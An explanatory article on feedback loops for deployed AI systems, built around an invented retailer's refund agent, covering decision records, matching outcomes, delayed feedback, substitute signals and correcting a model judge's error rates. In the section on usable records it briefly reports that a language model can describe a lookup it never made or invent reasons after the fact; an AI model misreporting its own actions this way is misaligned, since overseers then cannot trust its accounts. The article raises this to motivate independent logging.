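# Feedback loops for deployed AI: linking decisions to outcomes and corrections

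## What connects an AI decision to its outcome and a correction

A feedback loop for a deployed AI system is the process by which the organisation running it finds out what the system's decisions led to and changes something as a result. Lenders use AI systems to judge loan applications, news sites to order articles, and software teams to write code. The consequences appear after the decision, sometimes long after, and are often recorded in a different department's files.

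The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions, whether or not it built the underlying model. Its feedback loop has six steps. The system makes a decision, and the operator then records it, observes the outcome, judges whether the decision was right, makes a correction, and checks that it worked.

### One wrongly denied refund

In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI agent that decides refund requests. Of the 10,000 requests it handles each day, the agent denies 2,000 (20%) and decides 400 (4%) wrongly. The 400 errors include both wrongly denied and wrongly approved refunds.

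On 3 March a customer asks for a refund on a cracked kettle. The retailer allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and her parcel arrived 23 days ago. The AI agent counts from dispatch, 11 days earlier, gets 34 days and denies the request. The retailer's software records this decision, including the input, the agent's version and confidence, the action taken, and an identifier that links later events to the record. On 15 March the retailer observes an outcome when the customer complains and attaches the carrier's delivery notice. An employee compares the notice with the record and the rule, and judges the denial wrong. The retailer refunds her on 18 March. Engineers trace the fault to the date field and release a fix on 2 April. Someone confirms that the money arrived, and over the following weeks the team reviews late-delivered parcels to see whether wrongful denials have fallen without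 a rise in wrongful payments.

An outcome here means what happened in the world after a decision, not how the output looked. The agent's message to the customer may have been courteous, fluent and correctly formatted, but she still lost money. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model's outputs and the effects of deployment on people and institutions over time.

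Outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so operators use a substitute signal that is easier to observe, such as a star rating, an edit, or another model's grade. These signals usually come from feedback buttons and incident logs, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that both can lag behind events and suffer from survivorship bias. For example, feedback buttons miss customers who give up after a denial.

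A corrective action is any change the operator makes because of an outcome, from reversing one decision to retraining or withdrawing the system. The loop delay is the time between a decision and the moment a correction prompted by its outcome takes effect. In the kettle case, the delay was 15 days for the payment and 30 days for the repair to the date field. During those 30 days the agent decided another 300,000 requests, and it used the same faulty count for every one that involved a late-delivered parcel. Loop delays range from seconds to months, and this variation causes much of the difficulty.

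### What goes missing with each step

Without a record, the employee who receives the complaint of 15 March cannot tell which version of the agent handled the request or what date it used. She may pay out of goodwill, but the date fault remains because nothing connects this complaint to the next one like it.

An operator who doesn't observe outcomes knows only what the system did. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a feedback loop for AI coding agents and names incomplete versions of it. It calls a system that collects records but never analyses them a "log sink", and one that diagnoses problems but tracks no outcomes a "dashboard". An ordinary office dashboard may display outcomes, but nothing connects what it shows to a change in the system. The retailer could watch wrongful kettle denials on a screen for a year and keep making them.

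In control engineering, Peet's *Lecture 1* defines an open-loop controller as one that has actuation but no measurement. A team is running an open-loop controller if it retrains its model on the first of every month regardless of what happened the month before.

An outcome usually doesn't show whether a decision was right, but it can look as if it does, so judging is the easiest step to overlook. A complaint may come from a customer the agent wronged or from one it rightly refused. If the retailer trains the agent on raw complaints, the agent learns to pay customers who complain, whether or not they are owed money.

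Without the final check, the operator doesn't know whether a correction worked or caused new errors. Suppose the carrier sends no delivery date for one parcel in fifty, and the repaired agent treats a blank date as "still within 30 days". The fix has then introduced an error that nobody will notice until it shows up in the accounts. *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, from the SE-ML practice catalogue, calls for a full re-evaluation before any retrained model goes live and an automatic return to the old version if the new one does worse.

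Observing outcomes seems to be the least developed of the six steps in practice. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, found in four of its seven sessions that teams wanted to track outcomes but ran into organisational obstacles. The sample is small, but a literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), found a similar gap in published evaluations, which give considerably more evidence about technical detection than about effects on practitioners or the business.

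### The case, the system and the rule

The kettle case raised the questions of whether this customer should get her money and whether the agent counts days correctly. The retailer could also ask whether 30 days from delivery is a sensible rule. The first question concerns correcting the single case, the second correcting the system, and the third correcting the goal or rule that the system serves.

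The customer's case, the date fault and the rule each need a separate correction. Paying the customer doesn't stop the date fault from producing more denials. If engineers repair the date field, she still won't get her money unless somebody reopens her case. If the rule had said "30 days from dispatch", the agent would have applied it correctly, engineers would have had no fault to find, and only a different rule would have helped customers with slow parcels.

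The people entitled to make these changes differ too. A complaints clerk can reverse a denial, an engineering team can change how the agent reads a date, and whoever is responsible for the retailer's finances and legal duties decides the refund policy. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes it a design principle that feedback needs an identified destination and that learning something does not itself authorise a change to the deployed goal. This matters most where the system learns automatically. An agent that retrains on overturned denials will become more lenient, and after enough rounds the retailer's refund policy will have changed without anyone deciding to change it.

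### Feedback nobody planned

Feedback loops can also arise without an operator building them, because decisions change the world that later inputs come from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts such loops by the part of the process that the decision affects.

| What the decision changes | Example in Pagan and colleagues | What it could look like at the retailer |
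|---|---|---|
| Who turns up (sampling) | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so new data come from native speakers | Customers with a wrongful denial shop elsewhere |
| The person (individual) | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Easy refunds lead customers to order three sizes and return two |
| What the system sees of the person (feature) | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Each denial adds to a count of rejected claims that the agent reads next time |
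| The training data (ML model) | A hiring model learns only about people whom the firm hired | The warehouse inspects only goods that the retailer refunded |
| The result itself (outcome) | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | A denial provokes a card dispute, which later training data treat as a sign of fraud |

Operators are most likely to miss the problem in the training-data row, because it arises within a loop they designed. The retailer retrains the model each month so that it learns from experience, but the training data covers only requests the agent approved, since only those lead to a returned kettle that somebody can examine. When the agent wrongly denies a request, nobody examines the kettle, so the mistake never enters the data. The model can therefore grow more confident in its mistakes even when every part of the pipeline works as intended.

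Unplanned feedback is not always harmful. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, depending on which loops are present together. They also note that a changed outcome closes a loop only if the operator uses it again, for instance in retraining. Otherwise, the higher interest rate still hurts the borrower, but the outcome has no effect on the model.

Adding a human reviewer does not create a learning loop either. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that deployed decision systems mostly apply a model that has already finished training. An employee who reviews each denial before it goes out may catch errors, but the system will keep making the same ones unless her corrections reach the model, the rule or at least a record that someone reads.

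### From millstones to the Decision Service

Engineers built feedback loops long before software existed. Millstones tend to separate as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so eighteenth-century millwrights built devices that sensed the speed and pressed the stones back together. In *History of automatic control*, Bissell singles out Thomas Mead's versions, which used a centrifugal pendulum to sense speed and influenced the steam engine governor.

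The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory in 1868. Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, a catalogue page on one of the devices involved, describes his paper as the foundation of cybernetics. Maxwell, in *On Governors*, separates a moderator from a true governor. A moderator pushes back in proportion to the error. If P is the driving power, R the resistance, V the intended speed and F the strength of the push, the machine settles at

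speed = V + (P − R) / F

A lasting increase in P therefore leaves the machine permanently too fast. A stronger corrective push reduces the error but never removes it. In a governor, a separate moving part keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the speed is too high, so the machine returns to exactly V. A complaints desk that pays each wronged customer is loosely a moderator, because it limits the damage without removing the cause.

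Maxwell also found that correction can be too strong. Increasing a governor's power past a certain point generally produces an oscillation that grows until the governor reaches the limit of its movement. Fleeming Jenkin's adjustable governor showed this in practice, in what Maxwell calls a "dancing motion". FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a modern control textbook, lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can destabilise a system and tends to carry sensor noise into it.

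A governor has an advantage over an AI operator because it continuously senses the quantity it controls. Learning software often receives only a proxy, and its own choices determine which proxies it receives. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warned that live systems often end up influencing their own behaviour if they update over time, which makes it hard for a team to predict what a model will do before releasing it. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own training data, and the paper suggested adding some randomisation or keeping part of the data out of the model's reach. Sculley and colleagues were more worried about hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving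 either changes what people click on in both. The systems can even belong to different companies, and a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model may alter the bidding of a rival firm's model.

A year later, a Microsoft team described the Decision Service, which put much of the loop into one product (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*). The service repeatedly picks one of several actions, such as which article to place at the top of a news page. It makes some picks at random so that it also learns about choices it would not otherwise have made. When it makes a decision, it logs the context, the action and the probability of that action under a key. When a reward such as a click arrives with the same key, the service joins it to the logged decision. It waits the same fixed period before learning from each decision, because otherwise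 articles that attract quick clicks would look better than they are. On the MSN homepage, it waited 10 minutes and deployed a new model every 5 minutes.

In a two-week test on one part of that page, clicks were more than 25% higher than with the editors' own ordering. On a second part, which had ten times the traffic, they were 5.3% higher. In a different experiment, the team left the loop open by training a model on one day's data and then freezing it. The frozen model's click rate was 73% of a fresh model's on the next day and 46% on the day after.

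Measured against the six steps, the Decision Service was strong from decision to correction, but its one weakness was that it used clicks, a substitute signal, as its reward. The team also measured sessions per user and average session length, and found that they held steady or improved. Checking was less complete. The service could estimate in real time how an earlier model would have performed on the same traffic, which an automatic return to that model would require, but customers were still only planning alerts.

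### When one request takes a hundred steps

MSN's loop relied on each decision leading to one action and one reward within ten minutes. AI agents don't fit this pattern. An agent handling a refund request might look up the order, query the carrier, examine a photograph, write to the customer, and wait before issuing or refusing the refund.

An agent gets plenty of feedback while working on such a case. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how each action changes the state of the environment and returns an observation, which the controlling software uses to choose the next step or stop. This feedback helps the agent finish, but it doesn't show the operator whether the result was right. For example, a "refund issued" message from the payment system confirms that the transfer went through, but not that the retailer owed the money.

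An outcome results from the whole chain of requests in a task. Hou and colleagues observed coding agents in one small deployment for 93 days and captured 51 sessions, which ranged from 1 to 526 turns, with a mean of 107. Finished code may appear hours after a session ends, so at run time an abandoned session looks the same as one whose result has yet to appear. They therefore argue for evaluating each task instead of each request. In a scenario they use to illustrate this, a team sends its longer jobs to a cheaper model and the price per request drops 60%, but two weeks later total spending has gone up. Records of individual requests would not explain the increase, because they omit the chains of retries and whether any task ended in accepted work. Hou and colleagues say that their prototype tests whether the data gaps are real and has not yet shown that any feedback loop improves outcomes.

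In longer chains, the correction can also belong at an earlier step than the one where the failure appears. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent whose reports keep missing their deadline because it discovers inconsistent source data too late. Checking the sources earlier may help more than buying a stronger writing model. In the kettle case, the denial came at the end of the chain, but the error was near the start, in the choice of a date. The survey leaves open how to apply a successful fix to work already in progress. The retailer would face that problem on 2 April, when some of its refund conversations would be half finished under the old count.

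## Recording each decision and matching it to a later outcome

To handle the refund conversations that were half finished on 2 April, the retailer has to know which ones had already used the old day count, and it can only learn this from its decision records. A decision record is the stored account of one decision. Someone uninvolved in the case should be able to use it weeks later to reconstruct what the agent did.

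### What a usable record contains

| Field | Question it answers | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | Which decision does this complaint belong to, and how old is it? | Request and order numbers, 3 March |
| Input | What information did the agent receive? | The customer's message, her photograph, the dispatch date |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Which change could have caused this? | The release that read the wrong date field |
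| Steps taken | Where did the error enter? | Looked up the order, took the dispatch date, counted 34 days |
| Action | What did the agent do? | Denied the refund |
| Confidence | Could the operator have picked this case out in advance? | High, since 34 is clearly more than 30 |
| Probability of the chosen action, if chance played a part | How likely was a different answer? | Not needed, as the agent made no random choice |
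| Human override | Did a person change the result, and why? | An employee reversed the denial, citing the delivery notice |

The input field should hold what the agent received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes material that entered an agent's context from material it could have looked up. The kettle's delivery date was in the carrier's system, so a note that the agent "had access to carrier data" would be true but would hide the fault. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of research software in which models choose the next step, also recommends recording the state of any preprocessing. That would cover a day count that another program calculated before the agent received it.

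An agent's description of its steps is weak evidence, because a language model can describe a lookup it never made. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore compares the agent's account with what three independent monitors captured of its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough input to run the decision again, and warns that this is different from asking a model for its reasons afterwards, since the model may invent them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves out raw reasoning because reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, raise privacy problems, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log them. Leaving them out would matter little for finding the kettle fault, as the steps and the dates are enough.

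The version field is easy to leave out, but without it, a regression (a fault that appears when a change breaks something that used to work) can be impossible to trace. Suppose the retailer tries a new prompt on 10% of its 10,000 daily requests. The new prompt gets 14% of its decisions wrong, and the old one still gets 4% wrong. That makes 140 errors from the new prompt and 360 from the old one, so the overall error rate rises from 4% to 5%. If every record includes the prompt version, an analyst can calculate the error rate for each prompt and see that the new one is worse. She can't use the date to separate the errors, because both prompts ran on the same days. Without the version, a model update or a change to the carrier lookup in the same week would explain the rise equally well.

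The field must also identify the model that actually answered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a display name such as "coder" can refer to several model versions. In a controlled trace of 60 requests, Hou and colleagues found that the coding agent's transcript named the wrong model. It listed claude-sonnet-4-6, but the gateway (a proxy that passes an agent's requests to a model provider) had sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7.

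Published formats for recording decisions don't always include the inputs and the model's identity. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out ten compulsory fields, including an identifier, the output, a timestamp and whether a person overrode the result. The lightest of its three tiers adds little to these, so it omits both. A retailer that used this tier for every refund could prove that a decision took place but could not trace a faulty prompt.

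Vendors' default traces have gaps too. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) tried to rebuild decisions from worked examples in six vendors' trace formats and recovered between 42.9% and 85.7% of the properties sought. Only the gap in the agent's reasoning didn't depend on the vendor. The percentages are rough because the study used one example per vendor, one annotator and Solozobov's own schema, but they are reason enough for an operator to try rebuilding a few of its own decisions before it needs to.

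An empty field is also ambiguous. A blank override field could mean that nobody intervened, that the software failed to record the override, or that an older format stored it elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that each record include its format version.

### Why recording has to start at run time

Some of this information exists only briefly. By the next day, the carrier may show a different status and an engineer may have edited the prompt. If the agent chose at random, nobody can reliably work out the odds of that choice later. Many failures also leave no data to collect.

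This second problem is the main argument of Hou and colleagues, whose feedback loop for coding agents has five stages:

1. The agent runs on a developer's machine.
2. Local software combines the gateway's log with the agent's transcript into records, and links them to a session and a task.
3. Analysts group the records, for example to find the stage at which tasks most often fail.
4. The team intervenes with coaching, a workflow template, a guardrail or a different rule for choosing models.
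5. The team compares later records with a baseline to see whether the change worked.

The loop starts with the running agent because commits (saved code changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge them) exist only for work that reached those stages. Hou and colleagues call such data a "biased sample of surviving work". In one of their scenarios, an agent hits a rate limit, sends a malformed tool call, falls back to a cheaper model that writes a faulty patch, and gives up after several failed repairs. The session cost money but left no trace in the code repository, so collecting more commits wouldn't capture sessions like it.

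Their 93-day deployment also showed how much a single recording point can miss. Of 6,775 requests in the agents' transcripts, only 91 had gone through the gateway. The other 98.7% used a subscription login that bypassed it. That share reflects how one small group logged in, so it is weak evidence about other companies, but a gateway would miss requests wherever developers use such logins. The transcripts were also incomplete, because they did not record which provider had finally served a request.

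For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had opted in to a logging tool. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits, so anyone studying the commits alone would miss the rest.

Even this dataset may lack sessions that people abandoned. A model judge (an AI model that grades another system's work) gave the captured sessions a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that counting sessions the tool missed as zeros would lower the mean to 65.9 if they made up 10% of all sessions, 58.6 at 20% and 51.2 at 30%. The true share is unknown. The survival figure has also changed between releases of the dataset. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites 44% from an earlier release, which had 6,000 sessions. The agents may have improved in between, or the later volunteers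 may have worked differently.

The retailer would create the same bias if it opened a record only when the agent reached a decision. A customer who closes the chat after the agent's third request for a photograph would be missing from the figures. It's safer to open the record at the first message and mark it "abandoned" if nothing happens within a set time.

### Attaching the outcome

When the decision and the outcome share an identifier, such as a request number entered on the complaint form, software can easily join them. Without one, matching involves guesswork. Hou and colleagues propose matching coding sessions to commits by repository, branch, files touched and closeness in time. They joined their gateway records to transcripts by timestamp, model name and token count, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured how often these matches are wrong. A retailer has the same problem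 when a customer with two kettle orders complains by email without giving a request number. A wrong match can attribute one agent version's error to another, so it's worth checking a sample of matches by hand.

The outcome should go into a new entry that points to the original record. In Solozobov's decision schema, the software seals each record when the decision is made and adds later facts as linked records with the same decision identifier. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) recommends database permissions that let staff add entries but not change or delete them, and asks for a named reviewer and a reason for every human intervention. In the kettle case, the denial, the complaint and the payment would each have an entry. If the employee changed "denied" to "refunded" instead, the agent's mistake would look like a correct approval. The retailer would also lose the record of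 the 12 days between denial and complaint, and it needs to know such delays to interpret its recent figures.

Records that match decisions to later outcomes seem to be rare. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect run-time signals, the model's history and human accountability in a closed loop.

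### When the outcome comes late

Suppose half of the errors that customers ever report are reported within 7 days of the decision. For the retailer's current release, which has run for months, customers eventually report errors in 2.0% of requests. That is only half of the agent's errors, partly because customers who receive money by mistake rarely complain.

A new release goes live on 1 June. By 8 June, complaints have exposed 100 errors among the first day's 10,000 requests, or 1.0%. Next to the old release's 2.0%, the new one looks twice as good. In fact it is heading for about 2.0% as well. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, who predict purchases after clicks on advertisements, use the relation behind this correction:

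rate seen so far = eventual rate × share of outcomes that have arrived by this age

Here 1.0% = eventual rate × 0.5, which gives 2.0%.

The decisions in the calculation must all be the same age. If the retailer pools the whole first week, most requests are younger than 7 days and have had less time to produce a complaint. Suppose half of the remaining complaints arrive in each 7-day period. Only about 28% of the eventual complaints would have arrived by the end of the first week, so a release with an eventual complaint rate of 2.0% would show 0.56%.

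The calculation also assumes that complaints arrive as fast as they used to. Early figures alone can't confirm this because, as Li and colleagues point out, a low eventual rate and slow arrival look the same in a short window. If the new release added a one-tap complaint button, perhaps 80% of complaints arrive within a week, and a first-week rate of 1.0% implies an eventual rate of 1.25%. If its denial message asks customers to wait two weeks before getting in touch, perhaps only 25% arrive within a week, and the same 1.0% implies an eventual rate of 4.0%.

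The retailer can test the assumption by taking several older releases whose complaints have all come in and calculating the share that arrived within 7 days for each. If the shares are all close to 50%, the estimate of 2.0% is reasonable. If they range from 35% to 65%, the estimate for the new release should be a range from about 1.5% to 2.9%.

As a second test, the team can keep counting complaints about the requests of 1 June. On the old pattern, about 50 more should arrive in the second week. If only 10 arrive, customers are probably complaining sooner than before, and the new release may really be better. If 90 arrive, that would suggest customers are taking longer to complain. The team should also check for changes in how customers complain, since a new form or a holiday could shift the delays even if the agent stayed the same.

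A refund team can measure how long complaints take to arrive by grouping them by the date of the decision. If the team instead takes all the complaints that arrive today and checks how old their decisions are, the result depends on how many requests the retailer handled on each earlier day. With steady traffic, about 200 valid complaints arrive daily, 100 of them about decisions from the past week. If a sale doubled the number of requests over that week, those 100 would become 200, while older decisions would still contribute 100. Two thirds of complaints would then seem to arrive within 7 days, although customers were complaining no faster than before, and the new release's 1.0% would wrongly lead to a forecast of 1.5%. Li and colleagues found this distortion in advertising data and correct for it in their model.

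An "eventual" outcome also needs an end date. Li and colleagues count purchases made within 30 days of the click. They tested their model for eight days on 10% of the traffic in the video app Kwai's advertising system, but calculated the results only after every click had had its full 30 days, more than five weeks after the test began. Purchases and other conversions were up by 2.061%.

### Waiting windows and delayed-feedback models

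To compare two releases, the retailer can use each one's rate at 7 days instead of an eventual rate. The old release was also at 1.0% after 7 days, so the apparent improvement disappears. This method still requires errors to surface after similar delays in both releases, and it misses errors that always surface late, such as those a customer notices on a monthly card statement. It's probably the best place to start for most release decisions.

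Retraining is harder, because each example needs a label. With a fixed waiting window, the operator waits the same time after every decision (ten minutes in the Decision Service) and then treats a missing outcome as a "no". A short window creates false labels. With a 7-day window, the retailer would mark as correct half of the wrong decisions that complaints eventually expose. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) calls the resulting mismatch between training data and reality a "feedback shift". A 30-day window gives much better labels, but the agent can't learn from a decision until a month later. How much that delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. It would be ruinous for news headlines, as MSN's frozen model showed, but a refund policy may barely change in a month.

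Delayed-feedback models are designed to learn from recent cases while allowing for outcomes that may still arrive. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes the approach that Olivier Chapelle introduced in 2014. It treats a recent case with no outcome as unlabelled, not as a "no". One model estimates whether the outcome will ever come, a second estimates how long it will take, and the two are trained together. In the refund example, a request that starts with a 2.0% chance of a valid complaint still has a chance of about 1.0% after seven days without one. Yasui and Fujita instead keep the incomplete labels and give the training examples different weights to compensate for the missing outcomes.

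Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the waiting time into windows. The retailer might use days 1–7, 8–14 and 15–30. A quiet window counts as a "no" only once it has fully passed, so a ten-day-old request can already train the first part of the model but not yet the second. Each part estimates the chance h of a complaint in its window, given that none came earlier, and the parts combine as

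eventual rate = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)

Chances of 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.4% combine to about 2.0%, but each part learns from fewer complaints. Tejera Vicente and colleagues compensate by training the model at the same time on a more frequent event, such as a measure of how much users engage with a page.

These methods vary a lot in how much they help. Li and colleagues compared them on 15.6 million advertising clicks. Their lower reference was a model that waits one hour and makes no correction, and their upper reference was an impossible model that gets the final labels at once. Measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, Chapelle's method closed 24% of the gap between the two, Yasui and Fujita's closed 43%, and Li and colleagues' own closed 90%. On a second, industrial dataset, the figures were 5%, 29% and 90%. Teams often find their own method the best when they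 test it against others, so the modest results for the older methods may be more useful to an operator. Those results show that a delay model can recover little of the information missing when outcomes arrive late.

All of these models also need delays to stay reasonably stable, and Li and colleagues say that live systems meet this condition only approximately. Advertising is also a favourable setting because a purchase needs no interpretation. Someone has to decide whether a complaint is justified, which adds a delay that depends on staffing.

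### Keeping records and protecting privacy

The fields that explain a decision often describe a person. The kettle record may include the customer's name, her address and a photograph of her kitchen. Solozobov's work on the decision schema describes the legal conflict this creates in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and gives people a right to erasure. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the GDPR still covers its European customers.

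The schema's first remedy is to replace names with pseudonyms and personal inputs with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the data that lets someone check that a stored input hasn't changed. It doesn't reveal the input, so nobody can replay the decision from it. Hashing the dispatch date would have hidden the fault the engineers needed to find. The retailer could instead hash the address and keep the dates its rule depends on.

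A common way to expose tampering is to include in each record a hash of the one before it. Deleting a record then breaks the chain, which complicates erasure. Operators can keep the personal data in a separate store and put only a reference in the chain. They can also encrypt the data and destroy the key when a customer asks for erasure.

Another remedy is to record less. Solozobov suggests keeping full records for high-stakes decisions and less detailed ones for the rest. If the retailer kept full records for only a random 5% of requests, it would have them for about 20 of its 400 daily errors. It would do better to also keep full records for every denial and override. When staff remove something for privacy, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises marking it as withheld, so that nobody mistakes it for something the system never captured.

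Minimisation can also conflict with fairness. One study in Nirujan and colleagues' review examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that their logs rarely included fairness measures or results for subgroups. To learn whether its agent wrongly refuses non-native speakers more often, the retailer would need to record information about customers' language that it might otherwise have good reason to leave out.

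These records also include employees. Hou and colleagues warn that managers may be tempted to rank people by counts of retries or costs per developer. They propose that developers opt in and be able to withdraw, that reports cover only groups above a minimum size, and that companies ban ranking individuals by these figures. Their prototype processes transcripts on the developer's own machine, without sending the content of prompts to an outside collector.

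Hou and colleagues want limits on how long companies keep raw transcripts, but any limit has to allow for the time outcomes take to arrive. If the retailer deletes the agent's inputs after 30 days and a card dispute arrives on day 60, the retailer can still see that the agent denied the refund but can no longer check whether the denial was right.

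## Using substitute signals when the true outcome is missing

Even if the retailer keeps good records and waits, it won't learn the outcome of many decisions. Complaints eventually reveal only half of the agent's errors, so the retailer has to rely on substitute signals for the rest.

### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users do (edits, repeat contacts, abandonment) | Every conversation | Minutes to days | Very low, as software already logs it | Misses wrongful payments, and one act can have opposite causes |
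| What users say (ratings, complaints) | The minority who respond | Minutes for ratings, weeks for complaints | Low to collect, higher to verify | Over-represents angry and persistent customers |
| Human review of a sample | Perhaps 200 requests a day | Days | High: about 17 hours for 200 requests at five minutes each | Reviewers may lack the same facts as the agent, and they disagree on borderline cases |
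| Model judge | Every request | Minutes | Low per request, plus human labels to check it | Repeats the same mistake across thousands of cases |

User behaviour is a plentiful but ambiguous signal. A customer who closes the chat after a denial may have accepted it or given up. A developer who rewrites an agent's code may be fixing a bug or changing her mind about the feature. This ambiguity matters to companies that use such rewrites as a reward in training, such as Cursor, which makes a code editor.

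Ratings mostly measure whether people liked the result. Customers may leave five stars when the agent wrongly gives them $40 and one star when it rightly refuses. OpenAI had a similar problem after it used thumbs-up data to train GPT-4o.

Human review usually comes closest to the true outcome, but it takes skilled people a lot of time. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) say that checking a hospital's AI results by hand takes a prohibitive amount of time and expertise, and that radiologists often resist requests to verify results as they work.

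A reviewer also needs information that the agent lacked. In the kettle case, a reviewer who reads only the decision record sees 34 days and a 30-day limit, and agrees with the denial. She finds the mistake only if she opens the carrier's delivery notice. A model judge has the same limitation, so the retailer should give the carrier's data to both.

### Random samples and suspicious cases

Suppose staff review 200 requests picked at random. If the agent's error rate is 4%, they would find about 8 errors, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 8%. That range is wide, but the random selection makes the estimate of the agent's error rate unbiased.

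If they instead review 200 requests that a judge has flagged, and 40% of the flags are right, they would find about 80 errors for the same work. This is a much better way to find customers who deserve a refund, or to collect enough examples to trace a fault like the one in the date field. It can't give the overall error rate, though, because nobody has reviewed the requests the judge passed.

The retailer can combine the two by sampling flagged and unflagged requests separately and weighting the results. If the judge flags 8% of requests, 40% of those are wrong, and 0.87% of the rest are wrong, then

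overall error rate = 8% × 40% + 92% × 0.87% = 4.0%

The 0.87% is hard to pin down. In 200 unflagged requests, reviewers would expect fewer than two errors.

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), which checks the labels in a large set of chest scans, uses both a random sample and a sample of disagreements. Radiologists first annotated 100 random reports for 18 abnormalities to estimate how accurate the labels were. They then reviewed 100 cases in which the original label and a language model disagreed, 50 in each direction, and further disagreements for the abnormalities with the weakest agreement. The disagreements help show whether the label or the model tends to be wrong, but using them to estimate the labels' overall error rate would greatly exaggerate it.

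### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge reads one day's 10,000 refund requests and flags 800 decisions as wrong. The flagged rate of 8% isn't the agent's error rate, because the judge makes mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, here 0.80. Its specificity is the share of right decisions that it passes, here 0.95. If e is the true error rate, then

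flagged rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

The first term covers the real errors that the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Collecting the terms in e gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × e + (1 − specificity)

and solving for e gives

e = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the refund agent it gives

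e = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The judge flags 8% of the 10,000 decisions, although only 4% are wrong, because it raises more false alarms than it misses errors. It catches 320 of the 400 wrong decisions and misses 80, but it also wrongly flags 480 of the 9,600 right decisions, or 5%. Only 40% of the 800 flagged decisions are therefore real errors. If the retailer automatically reversed every flagged decision, it would fix 320 errors and create 480, leaving 560 wrong decisions instead of 400.

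Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they used language models to proofread radiology reports (*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*). They put 1,000 reports through three passes, which cut the number needing human review from 192 to 88. Precision (the share of flagged reports with a real error) more than doubled, and the number of errors found did not fall.

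The correction works badly with a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags right and wrong decisions at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, a one-point change in the flagged rate would move the estimate by almost 7 points, compared with 1.3 points for the refund judge.

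The retailer also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a strategy for choosing which cases to label to shorten that interval. For the refund agent, a one-point mistake in specificity shifts the estimated error rate by about 1.3 points, while the same mistake in sensitivity shifts it by about 0.05 points. Most of the labels should therefore go to decisions the agent got right.

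### When the judge's accuracy drifts

A judge can change when its provider updates the model, someone edits its prompt, or customers start sending different requests. Nirujan and colleagues review one study in which reordering prompts and examples changed a model's verdicts. They recommend that teams version, monitor and periodically revalidate their judges, as they would any other model.

Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92 while the refund agent stays the same. The judge now flags 320 real errors and 768 correct decisions, or 10.9% of requests. The old correction, which still assumes a specificity of 0.95, turns this into an estimated error rate of 7.8%, and engineers look for a nonexistent fault in the agent.

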